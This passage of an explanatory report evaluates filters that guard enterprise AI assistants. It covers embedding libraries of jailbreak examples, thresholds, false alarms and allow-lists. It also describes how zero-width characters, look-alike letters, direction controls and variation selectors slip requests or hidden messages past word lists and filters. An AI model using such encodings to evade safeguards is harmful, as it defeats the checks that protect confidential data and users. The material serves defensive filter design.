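If a question is confidential because of a fact it doesn't mention, the filter needs access to that fact. Telkamp and Hulsebos tried this with 23 tables of humanitarian data, nine of which contained sensitive information. Without guidance, GPT-4o-mini flagged all nine but also ten of the 14 harmless tables. When the researchers gave it the data-sharing rules for the country concerned, it still flagged all nine but only four of the harmless ones. Results with other models were mixed, and one began to miss sensitive tables. The improvement with GPT-4o-mini was also in false alarms, whereas the carmaker needs fewer misses. Still, a list of unreleased design changes could help the carmaker's filter recognize that the question about the bracket is confidential, which it can't tell from the wording alone.

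*SafeGPT* (2026) describes a related filter that compares each prompt with information from a company's internal documents to catch leaks that a search for names would miss. At the carmaker, a close match with an unpublished test report would be a warning sign. But the filter could also cause many false alarms, because a textbook question about door hinges would match the same report.

A simpler change would be to make the filter more cautious by lowering its threshold for blocking. The company could do this because the underlying model assigns a probability to each of the filter's two outputs, 0 and 1. The expert's 11 false alarms would be tolerable in this system, which still answers flagged questions. With the same setting, an assistant that refuses flagged questions would turn away about one legitimate request in ten.

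Companies that run such filters don't rely on them alone. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that checks prompts for personal and payment data before they reach an outside model. Its engineers believe the check reduces exposure but can't guarantee that nothing sensitive gets out, and they combine it with rules for each type of data and contracts with the model providers. A contract can limit what a provider does with a question that the filter missed, but it doesn't help when an employee has already read the wrong document.

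## Comparing requests with a library of forbidden examples

The carmaker had to train a model to recognise confidential questions, but a company can instead build a filter from the search engine's own method. The company collects examples of forbidden requests and converts them into embeddings, and the filter blocks any new request whose embedding is close enough to one of them. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built such a filter from 13,811 examples and tested it in four languages. With false alarms held to 1 per cent, it caught 92 per cent of the forbidden English requests in one test set and 3 per cent in another.

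### How the filter scores a request

The filter gives a request *x* the score

s(*x*) = max over *c* in *C* of f(*x*) · *c*

Here f(*x*) is the embedding of the request and *C* is the set of stored embeddings, called the library or codebook. All the embeddings have length 1, so f(*x*) · *c* is the cosine similarity between the request and a stored example *c*. The score is the request's similarity to the closest forbidden example, and the filter blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold.

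In the earlier example about engineers' pay, the company could replace its word list with a library containing one forbidden example, "engineer salaries". WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, a commercial filter of this kind, has a default threshold of 0.65. The table below applies that threshold to three of the earlier queries and to the question about the offer letter. The offer-letter question has the invented embedding (1, 0, 0).

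| Query | Similarity to the forbidden example | Filter | Similarity to the salary page |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what do engineers earn" | 0.88 | blocks | 0.94 |
| "What figure goes in the offer letter for a new engineer?" | 0.60 | allows | 0.80 |
| "holiday calendar" | 0.48 | allows | 0.36 |
| "payroll software is down" | 0.17 | allows | 0.22 |

The filter corrects both of the word list's mistakes by blocking the question about what engineers earn and allowing the one about crashed software. But it also allows the question about the offer letter, which is close enough to the salary page for the search to find that page. The filter measures a request's distance to the forbidden examples, while the retriever measures its distance to the page, and a request can be much closer to the page than to any example.

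The company could add the page's own embedding to the library. The filter would then block all requests close to the page, including some that other pages could answer. Removing the page from the search results would protect it just as well and leave those other answers available.

### Four test sets and four languages

Alanova and colleagues built their library from 15,237 English examples in a public dataset of attacks on chatbots. They removed duplicates and malformed text, then kept the examples that at least one of two other safety models also classed as unsafe. The forbidden requests are attempts to make a chatbot break its rules or produce harmful content, so the results show how well the method works in general but don't measure how well it protects confidential documents.

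The researchers translated their test requests from English into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, once with Google Translate and once with M2M100, an open translation model. They used four test sets:

- The same-source set comes from the dataset that supplied the library.
- Safe-Guard also consists mainly of formulaic attacks, but from another dataset.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on a wider range of subjects.
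- Aegis, from NVIDIA, is the most varied and covers many kinds of unsafe content.

The table gives the results for BGE-M3, one of three embedding models in the study. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

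| Test set | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Catch rate at 1% false alarms, English | Catch rate at 1% false alarms, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source | 0.83 | 0.77–0.81 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Safe-Guard | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.72 | 0.66–0.70 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis | 0.62 | 0.60–0.63 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The choice of test set matters far more than the language. Safe-Guard seems to be easy for filters. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a collection of datasets that included Safe-Guard. Leaving Safe-Guard out of the training reduced accuracy on it only from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent. Leaving out another dataset that mixes attacks with harmless requests reduced accuracy on that dataset from 94.5 to 69.1 per cent.

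The filter did badly on the same-source set even though its library came from there, probably because the harmless requests in that dataset also resemble the library. Keeping false alarms near 1 per cent required a threshold of 0.79, compared with 0.68 on Safe-Guard, and most of the forbidden requests scored below 0.79. Trained filters have similar trouble with harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested a detector that did almost perfectly on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related requests. In an office, questions about payslips or payroll software might cause the same problem.

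AUC can hide this weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including those with far too many false alarms to be usable. On the same-source set, the AUC was 0.83, but the catch rate was only about a quarter. For Chinese requests translated with M2M100, the embedding models BGE-M3 and multilingual-e5-large had fairly similar AUCs of 0.78 and 0.73, but at 1 per cent false alarms BGE-M3 caught 21.6 per cent and multilingual-e5-large caught 4.8 per cent. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the catch rate for each type of attack at a low false-alarm rate, with AUC as a supplement.

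### How many refusals are correct

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 50 are forbidden. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the filter refuses about 100 of the 9,950 legitimate requests. If the forbidden requests are like the English ones in Safe-Guard, the filter catches about 46 of them, and roughly a third of its refusals are correct. If they are like those in Aegis, it catches about 2, and about 2 per cent of its refusals are correct.

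Forbidden requests may be more common than this. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts the share of malicious queries in real deployments at roughly 8 per cent. At that rate, 800 of 10,000 requests would be forbidden, and the filter would make about 92 false alarms. If the forbidden requests were like those in Safe-Guard, it would catch about 735, and 89 per cent of its refusals would be correct. If they were like those in Aegis, it would catch about 26, and only 22 per cent would be correct. The higher base rate makes a refusal more likely to be correct, but the filter would still miss about 774 of the 800 requests like those in Aegis.

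A limit of 1 per cent is common because people stop trusting a filter that is often wrong. According to *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter, operators report that users start to ignore or bypass the detector when the rate exceeds about 1 per cent.

A threshold that meets a false-alarm limit on test prompts can exceed it on real ones. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on a curated collection of ordinary instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, which compares each request with 1,600 reference prompts, wrongly flagged 12 to 27 per cent of the harmless ones, depending on the language model it ran on. A company should therefore set the threshold using its own traffic. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, the documentation for another commercial filter, describes a mode that logs matches without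 blocking them, so that operators can look for false alarms before they enforce a rule. Because the log records only matches, someone also has to read a sample of the requests that passed to find any that the filter missed.

### The 96 per cent cut in successful attacks

Alanova and colleagues also sent the forbidden requests to three language models, with and without the filter, and counted how many got a harmful answer. On the same-source set, the filter cut that number by 96.2 per cent on average. At 1 per cent false alarms, however, the filter catches only about a quarter of the requests in this set, although they write in their abstract that the reductions were achieved under strict limits on false alarms.

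The two results can't come from the same threshold. Of 500 requests translated into Russian with M2M100, 214 succeeded against the model Qwen3-4B without the filter and 5 with it, so the filter must have blocked at least 209. At 1 per cent false alarms, it catches 22.2 per cent of these requests, or about 111.

The paper's success rates show how many requests the filter blocked. With the filter on, each rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of requests that got past the filter, so five successes and a rate of 62.5 per cent mean that 8 requests got past. For the other translated requests, between 4 and 14 out of 500 got past wherever at least one attack succeeded. The filter was therefore blocking at least 97 per cent of the forbidden requests, so its threshold must have been much lower than the one for 1 per cent false alarms.

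The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test, but its experiments on library size suggest how high the rate could have been. The results there fit a threshold of 0.66, which the researchers chose as a single setting for all languages. With the full library and English requests, they were:

| Test set | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source | 98.1% | 80.1% |
| Safe-Guard | 94.0% | 1.8% |
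| JailbreakBench | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| Aegis | 28.8% | 11.8% |

This filter would refuse almost 8,000 of an office's 9,950 legitimate requests if they were like the harmless ones in the same-source set. A threshold of 0.66 doesn't fully explain the 96 per cent cut, because at that setting the filter caught only 70 to 91 per cent of the translated requests. Either the threshold in the attack test was even lower than 0.66, or the 500 requests were unusually similar to the examples in the library.

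On Aegis, the filter cut successful attacks by 18.6 per cent on average. The success rates imply that it blocked 20 to 31 per cent of the requests to Qwen3-4B, about as many as in the experiments on library size. Its false-alarm rate in those experiments was between 7 and 12 per cent, so even this small reduction probably came with a false-alarm rate far above 1 per cent.

### Why a larger library raises both rates

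A request's score is its highest similarity to any example in the library, so adding an example can raise the score of any request, harmless or forbidden, but never lower it. If the threshold stays fixed, adding examples therefore means the filter catches at least as many forbidden requests as before and raises at least as many false alarms.

On the English requests in the same-source set, using the whole library instead of a quarter of it raised the catch rate from 94.8 to 98.1 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 63.2 to 80.1 per cent. On Aegis, the catch rate rose from 16.9 to 28.8 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 5.5 to 11.8 per cent. An operator could raise both rates similarly by keeping the smaller library and lowering the threshold. The larger library is better only if it catches more at the same false-alarm rate, a comparison Alanova and colleagues don't make.

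If the operator raises the threshold to offset the extra false alarms, new examples can make the filter miss requests it used to catch. For instance, after adding a hundred examples about salaries, the operator might have to raise the threshold so far that questions about the office move get through. Tehabsim and colleagues observed a similar trade-off in detectors that rely on reference prompts. When they changed the reference prompts to improve detection of one family of attacks and reset the threshold, detection of other families could get worse.

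A company can limit the damage by giving each subject its own threshold, or by adding examples only where it has found missed requests. Near copies of existing examples add little. A vague example, such as "tell me about the company's plans", may resemble half of what employees ask.

### One threshold for several languages

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends a library of known attacks and says one of its advantages is that it works in any language. Alanova and colleagues' results partly support this claim. On Safe-Guard, an English library caught most of the translated attacks without a translation step or examples in the other languages.

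The same threshold has different effects in different languages because translation tends to lower a request's similarity to the English examples, whether the request is forbidden or harmless. On the same-source set, the filter that caught 98.1 per cent of forbidden English requests caught 69.9 per cent of those translated into Arabic with M2M100, and its false-alarm rate fell from 80.1 to 29.0 per cent. A single threshold would therefore refuse more harmless requests in English and let more forbidden ones through in Arabic.

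Kong warns its customers that a prompt in another language can fall below the threshold and get past the filter. A separate threshold for each language would help, but the operator would need to detect the language and collect enough harmless requests in each one to set the threshold. The researchers fitted a threshold to each language and test set, so the catch rates at 1 per cent false alarms in the first results table already include the benefit of such tuning. There is also plenty of Russian, Chinese and Arabic text for training embedding models, so the filter may work less well in languages with less text, such as Swahili.

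Thresholds don't carry over between embedding models either. On English requests from Aegis, multilingual-e5-large gave almost everything such high similarity scores that a threshold of 0.80 flagged 98 per cent of the harmless requests. WSO2's default of 0.65 would be useless with that model. A company that changes its embedding model has to reset its thresholds.

### Admitting only questions on one subject

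A filter can also compare requests with examples of what it should allow. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested this in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* for a Japanese assistant that answers questions about export control, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. The assistant should answer "Where are laser oscillators regulated?" but refuse "What kind of disorder is ADHD?", mainly because unrelated questions cost the operator money.

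The researchers compared two ways of using 86 on-topic questions written by an expert. The centroid rule averages the questions' embeddings and refuses any request whose similarity to this average is below a threshold. The other method, a support vector machine (SVM), also uses 86 off-topic questions and learns a boundary that separates the two groups as widely as possible.

To test whether users could disguise off-topic questions, the researchers added one to five random export-control terms to each. The table shows the share of 336 off-topic questions that each method still refused with five added terms.

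| Embedding model | Centroid | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-multilingual-Gemma2 | 100% | 51% |
| BGE-M3 | 29% | 70% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 9% | 68% |
| Japanese BERT | 58% | 64% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 20% | 57% |

With four of the five models, the SVM refused more of the disguised questions than the centroid rule did. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid rule is more robust, but this is true only of the Gemma model, which took about ten times as long to run as Sentence-BERT on their laptop.

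Despite the perfect score, the filters may also wrongly refuse on-topic questions. The researchers didn't measure how often they refused new ones. With the Gemma model, the centroid rule refused 98.5 per cent of questions with one export-control term and 100 per cent of those with three or more. Rzepka and colleagues suggest that the extra terms dilute the question and move it away from the centre of the subject. If so, a genuine question that mentions several controlled items might also be too far from the centre. Testing the filter on on-topic questions that weren't used to set the threshold would show whether this happens.

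The same gap affects the English test. The researchers translated 34 off-topic questions into English, and the centroid rule refused all of them with three of the five models, including the BERT model trained only on Japanese. That model probably can't process English well, so with it the rule may also refuse a legitimate English question about laser oscillators.

### When to list what is allowed

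A filter that compares requests with forbidden examples lets unfamiliar requests through. Allowing only requests that resemble examples of permitted subjects works better against odd wording and unexpected languages, because the filter then refuses anything unfamiliar, as long as the operator can accept that this includes some legitimate requests.

A list of allowed subjects works best for an assistant with a narrow job. In Kong's *Only allow messages about a specific topic*, the list includes system administration, technical documentation and the use of productivity tools. An IT help desk with such a list could refuse questions about salaries and the office move even if nobody had thought of those subjects in advance.

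For a general office assistant, the list would have to be much longer. If the allowed examples covered 95 per cent of legitimate requests, the filter would still refuse about 500 of the 9,950, five times as many as a filter with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Comparing requests with the average of all the allowed examples would also work poorly if the examples covered several unrelated subjects. If questions about holidays had the embedding (1, 0) and questions about printers (0, 1), both would have a similarity of only 0.71 to the average, while a question about neither could have a similarity of 1. Kong and WSO2 avoid this by comparing requests with individual allowed examples.

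A list of allowed subjects also needn't mention any secrets. A library that blocks questions about the office move has to contain examples of such questions, so the library is confidential too. Kong's filter can optionally include the matching forbidden example in its refusal, a setting Kong recommends only for development or trusted internal users. An employee who asked about parking and received "headquarters relocation in March" as the matching example would learn about the move.

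Many assistants need lists of both allowed and forbidden examples. A human resources assistant should answer questions about payslips and pensions but not about a colleague's salary, though these subjects are close in meaning. Kong's filter accepts both lists and blocks anything that matches a forbidden example, even if it also matches an allowed one. It is still difficult to set a threshold that separates similar subjects. By default, the filter also checks only the user's latest message, so if a user asks a permitted question about how pay bands work and then asks "And which one is Anna in?", the second question contains little for either list to match. Kong lets operators include earlier messages in the comparison, which supplies the missing subject but mixes it with everything else the user has asked.

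## Text that looks the same but is encoded differently

A filter can miss a word on its list because software compares the numbers that stand for letters, and two different numbers can produce the same letter on the screen. Operators can solve most of this problem in English by cleaning the text before any component reads it, but the same cleaning damages ordinary words in some other languages.

### How software stores a word

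Almost all software now stores text in Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number called a code point. Capital A has the number 65, written as U+0041. Di Cristofaro (2025) explains in *Data interference* that a computer turns stored bits into a code point, the code point into a character, and the character into a glyph, which is the shape a font draws. People see only the glyph. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026), the standard now has 172,808 characters, and many of them look alike.

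Some letters have more than one encoding. The "é" in "café" can be a single code point or a plain "e" followed by a separate code point for the accent. Different letters can also look alike, and these are called homoglyphs. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are identical in most fonts but have different code points.

Invisible characters have no glyph. The zero-width space marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which don't put spaces between words. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect, and the joiner also combines emoji into new ones. In Di Cristofaro's example, the face with spiral eyes is encoded as a face and a "dizzy" symbol with a joiner between them. Direction controls set whether text is displayed from left to right or from right to left, which matters when someone quotes Arabic or Hebrew in an English sentence.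 They can make the order of the letters on the screen differ from the order in storage.

These characters often get into text by accident. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans the text of scanned books, reports that text-recognition programs sometimes insert zero-width spaces where they have no function. A scanned contract can therefore contain them even if nobody meant to hide anything. Word counts also become unreliable. Di Cristofaro tested a short sentence containing emoji and the word "love" in look-alike letters. A person would count eight words, but one program that linguists use counted nine and two others counted 13.

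### The 2023 search-engine experiment

In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) tested how search engines handled text that looks the same but is encoded differently. They were concerned about disinformation, because someone who copies an altered name from a social media post into a search engine might find only pages with the same altered name.

The researchers made altered copies of Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easy English with 224,219 articles. They loaded all the articles into Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that companies can run themselves. For Google and Bing, they put 100 of the articles on a public website, each in its original form and seven altered versions. They tried for a year to get Google to index the whole site, but it still left out some pages.

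They defined three scores. Disruption measures how much the results change when someone alters the query:

disruption = 1 − |*S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*x*′)| / |*S*(*x*)|

Here *S*(*x*) is the set of results for the ordinary query *x*, and *S*(*x*′) is the set for the altered query. If the ordinary query returns ten pages and the altered one returns three of those ten, the disruption is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The hiding score is 1 if an ordinary query fails to return the altered version of a page and 0 otherwise. The surfacing score is 1 if an altered query returns a page altered in the same way and 0 otherwise.

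The table gives average scores in percentage points above or below the result for unaltered text. The disruption scores for Google and Bing come from a separate test on the open web, in which the researchers made nine alterations to each of 100 questions.

| System and score | Zero-width space | Joiner and non-joiner | Look-alikes | Direction control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, hiding | 100 | 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 |
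| Google, surfacing | 6 | −5 to 6 | 58 | 59 |
| Google, disruption | 68 | 2 to 21 | 77 | 99 |
| Bing, hiding | 98 | 98 | 98 | 77 |
| Bing, surfacing | −11 | −25 to −5 | −27 | 2 |
| Bing, disruption | 87 | 61 to 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Elasticsearch, hiding | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Elasticsearch, surfacing | −98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bing chat, disruption | 23 | 18 to 27 | 93 | 100 |
| Google Bard, disruption | 37 | 23 to 28 | 100 | 100 |

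Google evidently removed the joiner and non-joiner, since ordinary queries still found pages full of them. It did not undo the other alterations. Bing and Elasticsearch treated every altered version as different text, so ordinary queries rarely found it. A surfacing score near zero means that altered queries found their pages about as reliably as ordinary queries found ordinary pages, which in Elasticsearch was nearly always. Google's scores were higher, and Boucher and colleagues suspect this is because it treated the unaltered pages and those with joiners as duplicates and showed only one of them, which lowered the score for unaltered text.

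The result for the zero-width space in Elasticsearch is unusual because neither ordinary nor altered queries found the altered pages. Boucher and colleagues infer that the engine ignored this character in queries. If so, an altered query would find ordinary documents even if the added character got it past a company's word list. Elasticsearch may instead have treated the character as a gap between words and searched for single letters.

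The researchers told the companies about the problem before publishing. Both chat services have since changed their names and underlying models, so the scores from the 2023 systems may not apply to their successors. The Unicode Consortium has also changed its advice on variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between two forms of a symbol, such as a plain heart and a coloured one. With version 18.0, it recommends that software make these characters visible when someone uses them outside the standard's rules. It cites research showing that sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications.

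### When an altered word leads to a leak

Suppose an employee pastes the word "salary" from a web page into the office assistant, along with an invisible character inside the word. The altered word doesn't match the company's word list, so the request passes. If the search also compares exact code points, it finds no salary page for the same reason. A leak happens only if some later component treats the altered word as "salary".

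The component that repairs the altered text may be the search engine itself. Google's disruption score for one of the two joining characters was only 2 points, so a query containing it returned almost the same pages as an ordinary query. This helps people who search the web, but if a company checked queries against an exact word list before passing them to such a search engine, a listed word containing the character would get past the filter and the search engine would still return results for it.

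A language model can do the same when it rewrites the user's question, and the 2023 results for Bing are weak evidence of this. Zero-width spaces changed 87 per cent of the results in Bing's ordinary search but only 23 per cent of the sources its chat service cited, even though the chat test put one between every two letters and the search test added only nine per question. The chat model probably recognised many of the words and searched for their normal spelling. The comparison is rough, because the chat test used article titles and the search test used full questions. Look-alike characters and direction controls confused the chat services almost completely, but today's models may read them better.

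An embedding model is harder to predict. It receives an altered word as a series of unfamiliar fragments, much as it receives a misspelt word. Li and colleagues tested embedding retrievers with both reworded and misspelt queries. The difference between newer retrievers built on large language models and older ones was clearer with misspelt queries. The test didn't include altered encodings, but it suggests that the same altered query could find the salary page with one embedding model and miss it with another.

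An answer filter has an advantage here because the model will normally reply in ordinary letters, however the user encoded the question, so a word list containing "salary" can still catch it. This fails if the protected document contains altered text and the model copies it. In another test by Boucher and colleagues, Grammarly's plagiarism checker missed every altered copy of 50 quotations. A filter that compares answers with confidential documents by exact wording could fail in the same way.

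Altered characters in documents also affect the filter on fetched passages. If a text-recognition program has left a zero-width space inside "salary" throughout a scanned report, the filter's word list won't match it. A keyword search may also miss the report, which is what the hiding score measures, but an embedding search can still find it through its other words. The company therefore has to clean its documents as well as its users' requests.

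### Cleaning one word step by step

Unicode defines four normal forms, which are standard ways to rewrite text so that equivalent versions become identical. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Two sequences are canonically equivalent if they represent the same character and should always look the same, like the two encodings of "é". Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants of a character that may look different, such as a superscript and an ordinary 5, or a full-width letter (a wide form used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters) and an ordinary one.

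The Unicode normalization forms NFD and NFC handle only canonical equivalence. NFD splits "é" into a letter and an accent, while NFC splits it and then rejoins the parts wherever Unicode has a single character for them. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace compatibility variants with the ordinary character.

The word "café" on a canteen menu can show what each step does. Here, someone has built it from a full-width "c", a Cyrillic "а", a zero-width space, an "f", an "e" and a separate accent. The wide "c" looks slightly odd, but anyone can read the word.

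| Step | Characters after the step |
|---|---|
| Original | full-width c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, f, e, accent |
| NFC | full-width c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, f, é |
| NFKC | c, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, f, é |
| Remove invisible characters | c, Cyrillic а, f, é |
| Replace look-alikes | c, a, f, é |

After the last step, the word is identical to the "café" that an employee would type. Each step repairs only one kind of change. NFKC replaces only compatibility variants, such as the full-width "c", which becomes an ordinary "c". *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden marks in text, points out that people often mistakenly assume NFKC takes care of look-alikes too. It leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because that is a letter of another alphabet, which Unicode keeps separate for Russian text.

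Removing characters can also undo normalisation. If the zero-width space stood between the "e" and its accent, NFC could not combine them. Removing the space afterwards would leave two adjacent code points, which would not match the single "é" in the index. Joining two normalised texts doesn't always produce a normalised text, so software should normalise the text again after removing or replacing characters.

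### Tables of look-alikes

No formula can find look-alikes, so somebody has to list them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides a list that volunteers and programs compiled by comparing characters across common fonts. The list maps each character to a representative of its look-alikes. For example, the Cyrillic "с" maps to the Latin "c", and the joined letter "œ" maps to "o" and "e".

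Software uses the list to compute a "skeleton" for each text. It first puts the characters in display order, in case the text mixes left-to-right and right-to-left text. It then converts the text to NFD, removes invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with its representative and applies NFD again. Two texts are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The Consortium's example is "paypal" in Latin letters and the same word with a Cyrillic "а".

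The Consortium warns against using skeletons as cleaned text, because they change ordinary writing too. The digit 1 and the capital "I" both become a lower-case "l", so "AI" has the same skeleton as the name "Al". A case-sensitive word list that used skeletons to block that name would also block every question containing "AI".

A filter can instead look for words that mix alphabets. This would catch "Paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" but miss "scope", which the Consortium notes can be written entirely in Cyrillic letters. It would also miss words written in Unicode's mathematical letters, which don't belong to any one alphabet, but NFKC converts these to ordinary letters.

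Look-alike characters also vary by language. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, which covers 40 languages, look-alikes for Bengali letters come mostly from Tirhuta, a related Indian script. A table of Cyrillic and Greek letters that resemble Latin ones would protect English text but give Bengali text almost no protection.

### Two tests on detectors of AI-written text

In October 2026, two studies measured how much cleaning text helps a classifier. Both tested detectors of AI-written text, which, like many content filters, compare a score with a threshold. Altered characters should therefore affect content filters similarly, though office questions are much shorter than the articles and essays in these tests.

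Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set the thresholds of nine detectors so that each flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary human texts. They then inserted zero-width characters into human and AI-written texts. One simple detector, which measures how predictable the words are to a language model, wrongly flagged 98.5 per cent of the altered human texts. Two trained classifiers flagged none of the altered AI texts. An office filter might likewise start blocking harmless questions or stop blocking forbidden ones, depending on how it works.

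The detector Fast-DetectGPT did better on ordinary text with a stronger language model than with a weaker one. But with the stronger model it flagged 99.9 per cent of the altered human texts as AI-written, compared with 2 per cent with the weaker model.

Shill and Nandi then removed the zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs and applied NFKC. This restored byte for byte 97 per cent of the documents that had inserted characters. The others differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original. The simple detector's rate of false accusations fell from 98.5 to 1.0 per cent, and all nine detectors again performed as they did on unaltered text.

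Look-alike characters were harder to repair. The same cleaning exactly restored only 31 per cent of the documents containing them, because the table lacked one Cyrillic letter that resembles a capital "I". The few characters left uncorrected had little effect on the detectors, which caught between 86 and 104 per cent as many AI texts as before the alterations. They affect a word list more, because one wrong letter is enough to prevent a match.

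Unicode's full list has 1,861 entries that map to ordinary English characters. It removed 98.0 per cent of the substituted letters, compared with 61.8 per cent for the short table. (The lower figure probably comes from the second of the two text collections, because in the first the short table missed only that one letter.) But the full list also changed 15 per cent of the unaltered documents, compared with 3 per cent for the short table. This increased the number of human authors falsely flagged by four of the nine detectors, while the short table did not increase it for any of them. Shill and Nandi recommend a table matched to the alterations an operator expects. But the operator has to guess those alterations, and the short table missed a letter even though its authors knew which program had made the substitutions.

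To test when cleaning helps, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained one version of their detector on original texts, some of which contained altered characters, and another on cleaned texts. They then tested each version with and without cleaning the test texts. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each combination caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Training texts | Texts to judge | AI-written texts caught |
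|---|---|---|
| Original | Cleaned | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% |
| Original | Original | 93.8% |
| Cleaned | Original | 79.5% |

Cleaning the test texts helped both versions. Almost all the improvement came from two of the twelve kinds of alteration, look-alike characters and zero-width spaces. For the version trained on original texts, cleaning raised the catch rate from 85.8 to 97.0 per cent on look-alikes and from 73.8 to 97.0 per cent on zero-width spaces. Cleaning made almost no difference on two other collections, which had no altered characters.

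Cleaning the training texts made the detector worse because it left fewer texts to train on and no examples of altered text. The collection included versions of the same article that differed only in their encoding. Cleaning made these versions identical, so the software deleted them as duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 remained.

The evidence for cleaning texts when the filter is used is much stronger than the evidence against cleaning the training data. When the researchers cleaned the texts to be judged, the two versions differed by only 2 points, while three training runs of a single version had differed by as much as 10.7 points. Training on the original texts is mainly useful as protection in case an update accidentally switches off the cleaning step. The version trained on cleaned texts would then drop from 94.5 to 79.5 per cent, while the other would still catch 93.8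 per cent. A company that trains its own question filter, as the carmaker did, could get the same protection by adding some altered questions to its training examples.

### Languages that need these characters

Both studies used only English texts, in which invisible characters hardly ever have a purpose. But in Persian, the non-joiner can change a word's meaning. The Unicode Consortium's example is a word that means "a letter" with the non-joiner and "names of" without it. In Malayalam, an Indian language, the word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without a non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a joiner to look right.

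A filter that refused every request containing these characters would turn away many people who write in Persian or Sinhala. Removing the characters is less harmful, because the search can still match two texts if the operator has removed them from both. But removal would make the Persian for "a letter" identical to the Persian for "names of", and the assistant might quote misspelt words. The Unicode Consortium's rules for names and other identifiers allow joiners only next to letters where they have a visible effect. An operator could apply similar rules to requests, removing a joiner from the middle of an English word but keeping it in a Persian one.

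NFKC can change the meaning of text in any language. It turns 10³ into 103 and ¼ into 1/4, so a meeting of "1¼ hours" becomes one of "11/4 hours". The Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text and says it is like changing capitals to lower case, which is useful for some comparisons but loses information. Mady and colleagues' cleaning also removed accents, which would turn "café" into "cafe". That is harmless in English, but in German the same step would turn "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already).

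Words and sentences that mix alphabets are often legitimate too. Japanese normally combines three scripts and frequently adds Latin letters. A Russian engineer may write "USB-кабель" for a USB cable, and brand names such as "Toys-Я-Us" also mix alphabets. The Unicode Consortium warns that a simple test for mixed-script look-alikes flags many legitimate strings. Its rules are also meant for short identifiers such as web addresses and user names, where an organisation can restrict the characters people use, but an office assistant has to accept whatever its users write.

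The *Institutional Books* project limits the damage by cleaning text at two levels. It stores and publishes text after light cleaning, which applies NFC and removes zero-width spaces but leaves all visible characters alone. It uses heavier cleaning, including NFKC, only to find duplicate passages, and never stores or shows the result. An office assistant could likewise compare heavily cleaned copies of the request and the word list, but give the language model lightly cleaned text, in which 10³ has not become 103. Even the light cleaning would need an exception for Thai and Khmer documents, where zero-width spaces may be correct.

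### Giving every component the same text

Many components already clean text in their own way. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of the programs that split text into tokens for language models, found that some apply NFC, NFD or NFKC while others leave the text unchanged. Without normalisation, a model can have two separate tokens for "é", one for each encoding. A filter and a search engine built on different models may therefore process the same request differently.

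If only the search cleans its input, it can find documents for requests that the filter failed to recognise. If only the filter does, an innocent user who pastes a word with a stray character gets past the filter but finds nothing. The language model should also receive the text that the filter approved. If the filter removes invisible characters before judging a request but the assistant sends the model the original, a message hidden in variation selectors would reach the model unchecked.

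The simplest solution is one shared cleaning program that runs when a request arrives and when a document enters the index. The filter, the search and the language model then all start from the same version of the text. Any heavier cleaning stays inside the component that needs it for a comparison, such as the word list. The company also has to clean the word list, since an entry typed with the accent as a separate character would not match the "é" in a cleaned request. It can keep the original request in a log, which helps investigators see whether someone inserted characters repeatedly.

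Unicode updates can cause mismatches again. Normalizing a text is guaranteed to give the same result in later versions of Unicode, provided the earlier version already had all of its characters. The list of look-alikes has no such guarantee, and the Consortium tells developers to rebuild any stored index that uses it when they install a new version. Otherwise the filter might compare a request cleaned with the new list to entries cleaned with the old one.

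Boucher and colleagues also suggest warning the user by highlighting unusual characters in the search box. This would help someone who has copied a word from a badly scanned document and can't see why the search fails. It would do little to stop someone who inserted the characters deliberately, so the assistant would still have to clean the text.

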